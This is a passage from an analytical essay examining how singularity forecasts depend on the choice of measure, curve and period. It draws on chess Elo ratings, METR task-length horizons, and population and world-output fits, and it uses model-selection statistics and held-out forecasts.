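| Length of task AI can finish (METR) | 2019–2026 | Exponential, perhaps faster | None | Models outgrew the tasks in 2026 |

Some of these results differ because the quantities behaved differently, as when population growth slowed while computing kept getting cheaper. But people can also reach different conclusions from the same history by choosing a different unit, curve or period.

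### The same progress in different units

Chess is a good example because it has a precise rating system. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, Ed Felten defends his earlier finding that the Elo rating of the best chess programs had risen in a nearly straight line for decades, by about 50 points a year. He had used that finding to argue that exponential gains in hardware and algorithms can bring slower gains in performance. Some readers objected that a steady rise in Elo amounts to an exponential improvement in quality.

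Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated 100 points higher is expected to score 64 per cent of the available game points. Felten describes an equivalent system, "ExpElo", which exponentiates the ratings and predicts results from their ratio. On the usual scale, a gain of 400 Elo points multiplies ExpElo by ten. The table follows a program that starts at an Elo rating of 2000 and gains 50 Elo points a year.

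| Year | Elo | ExpElo (start = 1) | Expected score against a player rated 2800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2000 | 1 | 1% |
| 8 | 2400 | 10 | 9% |
| 16 | 2800 | 100 | 50% |
| 24 | 3200 | 1,000 | 91% |
| 32 | 3600 | 10,000 | 99% |

The same improvement is linear in the second column, exponential in the third and logistic in the fourth.

Felten prefers Elo because chess officials adopted it long before anyone argued about AI, and because the US Chess Federation's skill classes are spaced 200 points apart. This is a sensible safeguard against picking a unit to suit a conclusion, but it doesn't establish that going from 3200 to 3400 is as big an improvement as going from 2000 to 2200. One commenter argued that players can only be ranked. Felten conceded that this might be right for chess, but thought other tasks had a natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition. Even there, whether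 progress looks steady depends on whether one measures errors or accuracy. If errors fall from 10 per cent to 5 and then to 2.5, the error rate halves each time, while the gain in accuracy shrinks from 5 points to 2.5.

A finite-time singularity is more robust to a change of measure than exponential growth, which becomes linear when we take its logarithm. For example, the hyperbola X = 50/(50 − t) becomes infinite in year 50. At years 49, 49.9 and 49.99 it equals 50, 500 and 5,000, and its logarithms to base 10 are 1.7, 2.7 and 3.7. The logarithm rises far more slowly, but it still becomes infinite in year 50. Ord discusses the equation dX/dt = e^X, whose solution is the logarithm of a hyperbola and so also becomes infinite in finite time.

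Taking logarithms turns exponential growth into a straight line but cannot remove a singularity date. But a rescaling can create one if it divides by a quantity that reaches zero, as happens when converting seconds per translated word to words per second.

A test score capped at 100 per cent cannot show an ability becoming infinite. Suppose an AI's ability X follows the hyperbola above, and its test score is X/(X + 9). The score is 10 per cent at the start, 18 per cent in year 25, 53 per cent in year 45 and 85 per cent in year 49. It reaches 100 per cent in year 50, when an observer would see only that the AI had mastered the test. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, credit METR with avoiding this problem by measuring task length, which has no upper limit.

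Chess ratings have a limit, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Felten considers a program that makes a mistake on one move in a hundred and plays 50 moves a game. It would make one mistake every two games on average, so he reckons it would take at least a quarter of the points from a perfect player. That puts it no more than about 200 points below perfection. He cites research by Ken Regan that puts perfect play at around 3600, about 100 points above DeepMind's AlphaZero. If that is right, progress would level off within a few years in both Elo and ExpElo. A correspondence chess master doubted the estimate and suggested checking it on endgames with seven pieces or fewer, for which complete tables of perfect moves exist.

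Small changes in a definition can matter as much as the scale. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the 50 per cent success threshold with a human baseline, so the horizon is the task length up to which a model is more reliable than people. By this measure, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for the 50 per cent horizon over the same period. These rates amount to 80-fold and 3.4-fold growth in a year.

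People and models both succeed less often on longer tasks, and the new horizon is the task length at which their two success curves cross. If a model's reliability falls only slightly faster than people's, the curves cross at a very long task length. If it falls no faster, they never cross and the horizon is infinite. A modest improvement in the model can therefore increase the horizon enormously. The measure may be useful for finding out when AI will match people, but it is a poor guide to how fast AI is improving.

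### What the quantity stands for

Ord finds it "remarkably unclear" what the growing quantity in a model of self-improving AI should represent, because researchers have no agreed conception of intelligence. Scientific progress is just as hard to measure. Hanson counted scientific journals, whose number had grown exponentially. Sandberg cites Rescher's law, which holds that the total number of first-rate findings grows only with the logarithm of total investment, although second-rate findings may grow in proportion to it. If total investment doubled every 15 years, the total number of second-rate findings might double too, but the total number of first-rate findings would rise by the same amount in each 15-year period.

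LePoire found yet another pattern for physics, roughly a logistic curve centred on 1925. He assigned discoveries to subfields such as optics and quantum mechanics, and estimated how complete each subfield was at different dates. By this measure, physics has been slowing down for a century, though a count of journals would show exponential growth over the same period. Both could be right, because journal counts measure activity, while LePoire was estimating how much remained to be found.

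Most singularity metrics measure what people mean by progress only indirectly. Population and research staff are inputs. Computing per dollar is a capacity, which people may use well or badly. Lists of milestones partly measure attention, since compilers remember recent events better. World output comes closer to measuring results, but it counts only those that people pay for. An input can track progress for centuries and then stop doing so, as population did when richer parents chose to have fewer children.

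Judged only by the shape of its curve, the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would be as good a singularity metric as world population, even though it doesn't measure technological progress. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, found that the two rose together from 1700 to 2000, with about 17.7 parts per million of extra carbon dioxide for each additional billion people. Both fit a hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2030. They stopped rising in proportion after 2000, when population growth slowed but carbon dioxide kept accumulating.

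### Why so many curves fit

Hyperbolic growth becomes infinite at a finite date, while logistic growth levels off, but the two curves look similar early on. If both start at 1 and initially grow by 2 per cent a year, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 100, they take about 26 years to differ by 25 per cent. By then the hyperbola is more than halfway to its singularity. A researcher can bring the curves closer still by adjusting the constants.

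Historical data are often too rough to show such a difference. Roodman uses the margins of error from HYDE, a Dutch database of past population and land use. These margins are 5 per cent for world population in 1900, 25 per cent for 1700 and 75 per cent for the year 1.

The same ambiguity affects recent AI data. METR's exponential fit to task length has an R² of 0.98. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the same 15 leading models and got an inflection point on 6 June 2025, before the newest of those models came out. The logistic curve's mean squared error was about twelve times smaller than METR's, but they acknowledge that the comparison is not fair. METR minimised errors on a logarithmic scale, which gives a factor of two the same weight at two seconds as at two hours. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in task length itself, so their fit depends almost entirely on the latest models.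 *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tries four families of curves, one of which levels off, and concludes that the choice between them depends on the forecaster's prior beliefs.

Later models made it possible to choose between the curves. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after that point, had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, so the ceiling should have been at most about four and a half hours. But *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, which raised GPT-5's estimate by 55 per cent. Even if the ceiling rose by the same percentage, it would be only about seven hours. Estimates for such long tasks are rough, but horizons did not level off as the logistic curve implied.

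Ge and colleagues did not intend their curve as a forecast. They also offer a model that multiplies two logistic curves, one for the basic abilities of language models and one for their training in step-by-step reasoning. The first has its inflection point in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. As one technology levels off, another can keep the total growing almost exponentially, but only as long as new ones arrive. François Meyer and Jacques Vallée proposed something similar in 1975. Sandberg reports that they found growth in fields such as power, speed and typesetting to be probably hyperbolic overall and made up of logistic curves for individual technologies. A slowdown in one technology is therefore weak evidence of a general slowdown, and decades of fast growth do not guarantee that the next technology will come in time to sustain it.

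R² is a poor guide here when the axes are logarithmic, as they were for the milestone lists. If the data are spread evenly over six powers of ten and the curve is typically wrong by a factor of two, R² is still about 0.97, and over ten powers of ten it is 0.99.

R² also doesn't depend on the order of the errors. In the online discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman remarks that even the Manhattan skyline "fits" world population if an error term can absorb every discrepancy. He recommends checking whether the errors look random. If an S-curve flattens after 1950 while the population keeps climbing, the later errors are all on the same side, and the curve probably has the wrong shape even if its R² is high.

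Letting the singularity date vary makes the fit even more flexible. Johansen and Sornette fitted world population with the curve 1/(t* − t)^α, trying three fixed values of t*. Yakovenko lists the exponents they found. The other columns show how much the population grows on each curve.

| t* | Exponent α | Growth 1500–1900 | Growth 1900–2000 | Growth 2000–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.88 | 3.4-fold | 3.6-fold | 2.6-fold |
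| 2040 | 1.01 | 3.9-fold | 3.5-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 2050 | 1.14 | 4.4-fold | 3.5-fold | 1.8-fold |

A later date makes the curve less steep, and a larger exponent makes up for it. For the twentieth century, the three curves are practically the same. They differ more before 1900, but by an amount close to the margin of error for the old population figures. They diverge clearly only after 2000, and all three were too high, since the population grew just 1.3-fold between 2000 and 2020. In Pedersen's fits to AI data, where the date could move freely, the best-fitting date was the latest his search allowed.

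The usual graph hides this problem because it plots the logarithm of population against the logarithm of the time left until t*, so changing the chosen date moves the points. Yakovenko suggests plotting 1 divided by the population against calendar time instead. A simple hyperbola then becomes a straight line that falls to zero at t*, and readers can see where the data deviate from the line without first assuming a date.

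### A fairer test, applied to population

A researcher can remove much of this freedom by deciding in advance what to measure, over which period and from which source. The next step is to compare several curves by the same measure of error, with a penalty for each adjustable constant. One standard choice, Akaike's information criterion, gives each curve a score:

score = n ln(S/n) + 2k

Here n is the number of data points, S is the sum of the squared errors and k is the number of constants. A lower score is better. With 24 data points, as in the 1960 doomsday paper, an extra constant has to reduce S by at least 8 per cent to improve the score.

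Penalizing extra constants isn't enough on its own. Adding Johansen and Sornette's waves to the population model cuts the typical error by about three quarters, which reduces S to about a sixteenth. With 19 data points, this lowers the score by 53, while the three extra constants raise it by only 6. The model with waves would have passed easily, yet the date it produced kept moving later. The criterion assumes that errors are independent, but neighbouring population estimates are not. Roodman warns that compilers fill gaps by interpolation, which can add "spurious information content" when someone fits a model to the data.

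The last step is therefore to hold back the later data and see which curve predicts them. Suppose an analyst in 1990 drew three curves through the population figures for 1960 (3.02 billion) and 1990 (5.28 billion). Each curve has two constants, so the penalty for the number of constants is the same for all three.

| Curve | 2000 | 2020 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 6.0 billion | 7.5 billion | 8.1 billion |
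| Exponential | 6.4 billion | 9.2 billion | 10.5 billion |
| Hyperbola, infinite in 2030 | 7.0 billion | 21 billion | 64 billion |
| Actual population (United Nations) | 6.1 billion | 7.8 billion | 8.3 billion |

The straight line forecasts much better than the other curves. But extended backwards, it reaches zero people in 1920, so anyone choosing a curve in 1990 from the longer record would have rejected it in favour of the hyperbola, which fit the previous centuries best but gave by far the worst forecast.

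The straight line isn't a law of population either. In *How Does World Population Grow?*, Downey points out that constant fertility would have produced exponential growth. Fertility instead fell at just the rate needed to keep growth linear, which he considers a coincidence unlikely to last. In *The World Population Singularity* he traces the fall to the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield farming in the mid-twentieth century. More food helped to improve health, education and incomes, child deaths fell, and parents chose to have fewer children, none of which was visible in the shape of the earlier curve.

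World output gives a similar result. *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines* lists the singularity date the model gives using only data up to a certain year. The last column shows how much time would have remained if the 1980 estimate had been right.

| Data up to | Predicted singularity | Years remaining | Years remaining if the 1980 date had held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 2014 | 34 | 34 |
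| 1990 | 2022 | 32 | 24 |
| 2000 | 2031 | 31 | 14 |
| 2010 | 2038 | 28 | 4 |
| 2019 | 2047 | 28 | Date already past |

If output had followed the fitted hyperbola, the predicted singularity date would have stayed roughly the same. Instead, it shifted 33 years later over a 39-year period. Random shocks could delay a real singularity for a while, but if the acceleration had stopped, we would expect the predicted date to recede almost as fast as time passes, as it did here.

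Yakovenko's newer forecast, which can be tested quickly, rounds off the hyperbola so that population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. His curve fits the figures from 1700 to 2023 well, but the United Nations put the population at 8.3 billion in October 2026, above his maximum. The gap is not decisive because he used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower, but the population is still growing.

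His argument for 2030 over 2040 or 2050 also depends on rounding off the curve so that the population peaks at t*. Under that assumption, only 2030 fits the years after 2000. In Kapitza's curve, yearly growth peaks at t* instead, and t* falls around 2000.

### How many independent results there are

Many predicted dates lie between 2026 and 2060, but they should not be treated as separate confirmations, because several of them are based on world population. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) and *Hominid evolution* (2010) add two more population-based dates to those already mentioned.

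| Source | Population data used | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| Taagepera | 400–1900 | Around 2000 |
| Von Foerster and colleagues | 1–1958 | 2026 |
| Yakovenko | 1700–2000 | 2030 |
| *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* | 510 to about 1950 | 2037 |
| *Hominid evolution* | Palaeolithic to 2000 | About 2040 |
| Johansen and Sornette | 0 to the 1990s | 2052 |
| Roodman | 10,000 BC–2019 | 2175 |
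| Yakovenko | 10,000 BC–1700 | 3130 |

The dates span more than eleven centuries. Those between 2026 and 2052 are close together largely because they come from fits that include the rapid growth of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

The measures also draw on overlapping data. Kremer, Roodman and Maddison all relied on McEvedy and Jones's population estimates. Yakovenko's figures before 1800 come from HYDE, which draws on McEvedy and Jones, on Maddison and on a third compilation that, according to Roodman, seems to copy a fourth. De Long calculated ancient output from Kremer's population series, and Hanson took his output figures from De Long, as did Johansen and Sornette. Published population estimates rarely differ by more than 30 per cent. Roodman attributes this to authors copying and adjusting one another's numbers, so the agreement does not show that the estimates are accurate.

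The milestone dates are related too, since Kurzweil and Korotayev both worked from Modis's list. Panov's list is the main exception, though it follows the same conventional periods of recent history. The AI measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics tasks and often test the same models. Figures for computing per dollar come from separate records, but cheaper computing is one cause of the progress in AI.

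A simple formula shows how much the overlap matters. If n estimates have the same margin of error s, and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average has a margin of

s × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n]

The average of three independent estimates of a singularity date, each with a margin of 20 years, would have a margin of about 11.5 years. If the estimates had a correlation of 0.9, the margin would be 19.3 years, so the second and third estimates would add almost nothing. Neither figure includes any error that all three share, such as assuming that past acceleration will continue.

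Defenders can reply that imperfect measures are still informative when they point the same way. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman appeals to research by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that forecasts improve when people consider a broad historical pattern as well as the details of the case. He thinks critics worry too much about the exact exponent. In his equation for output, growth accelerates whenever B is above zero, whether it is 0.5 or 1. Replacing the smooth curve with Hanson's steps doesn't remove the acceleration either, because each step was far faster than the one before.

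Roodman's results also change little if the ancient figures contain large errors. In one test, he multiplied every value for world output by a factor that reached 2.7 for the earliest dates and shrank to almost 1 for recent ones. In another, he divided by the same factor. The median singularity date moved only from 2047 to 2043 and 2050, and B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62.

This is a good argument about the direction of long-run change. Population, output and computing all grew much faster in the twentieth century than in the eighteenth, and no plausible error in the data would reverse that. But the measures overlap, which limits how much evidence each one adds. Suppose a result is twice as likely if the long-run trend is accelerating as if it is not. Four independent results would multiply the odds of acceleration by 16, but four versions of the same result would only double them.

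The argument is weaker when applied to dates and to the present. Errors in ancient data hardly affect Roodman's singularity date, but changing the year in which the data ends shifts it by decades. The measures also no longer all show the same trend. Population growth has slowed since about 1970 and world output has not accelerated, while some measures of AI have recently sped up.

Roodman also argues that even a little confidence in the hyperbolic model should change a forecast. The model makes extreme growth so likely that the expected value of future output is infinite, and it stays infinite when the model is mixed with a conventional forecast. But this holds whether the model gets a weight of one half or one in a billion, so it doesn't depend on how well the model fits. His more modest conclusion, that forecasters should take extreme outcomes more seriously, depends on the model's weight,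 which should be lower because its predicted singularity date has been moving later for forty years.
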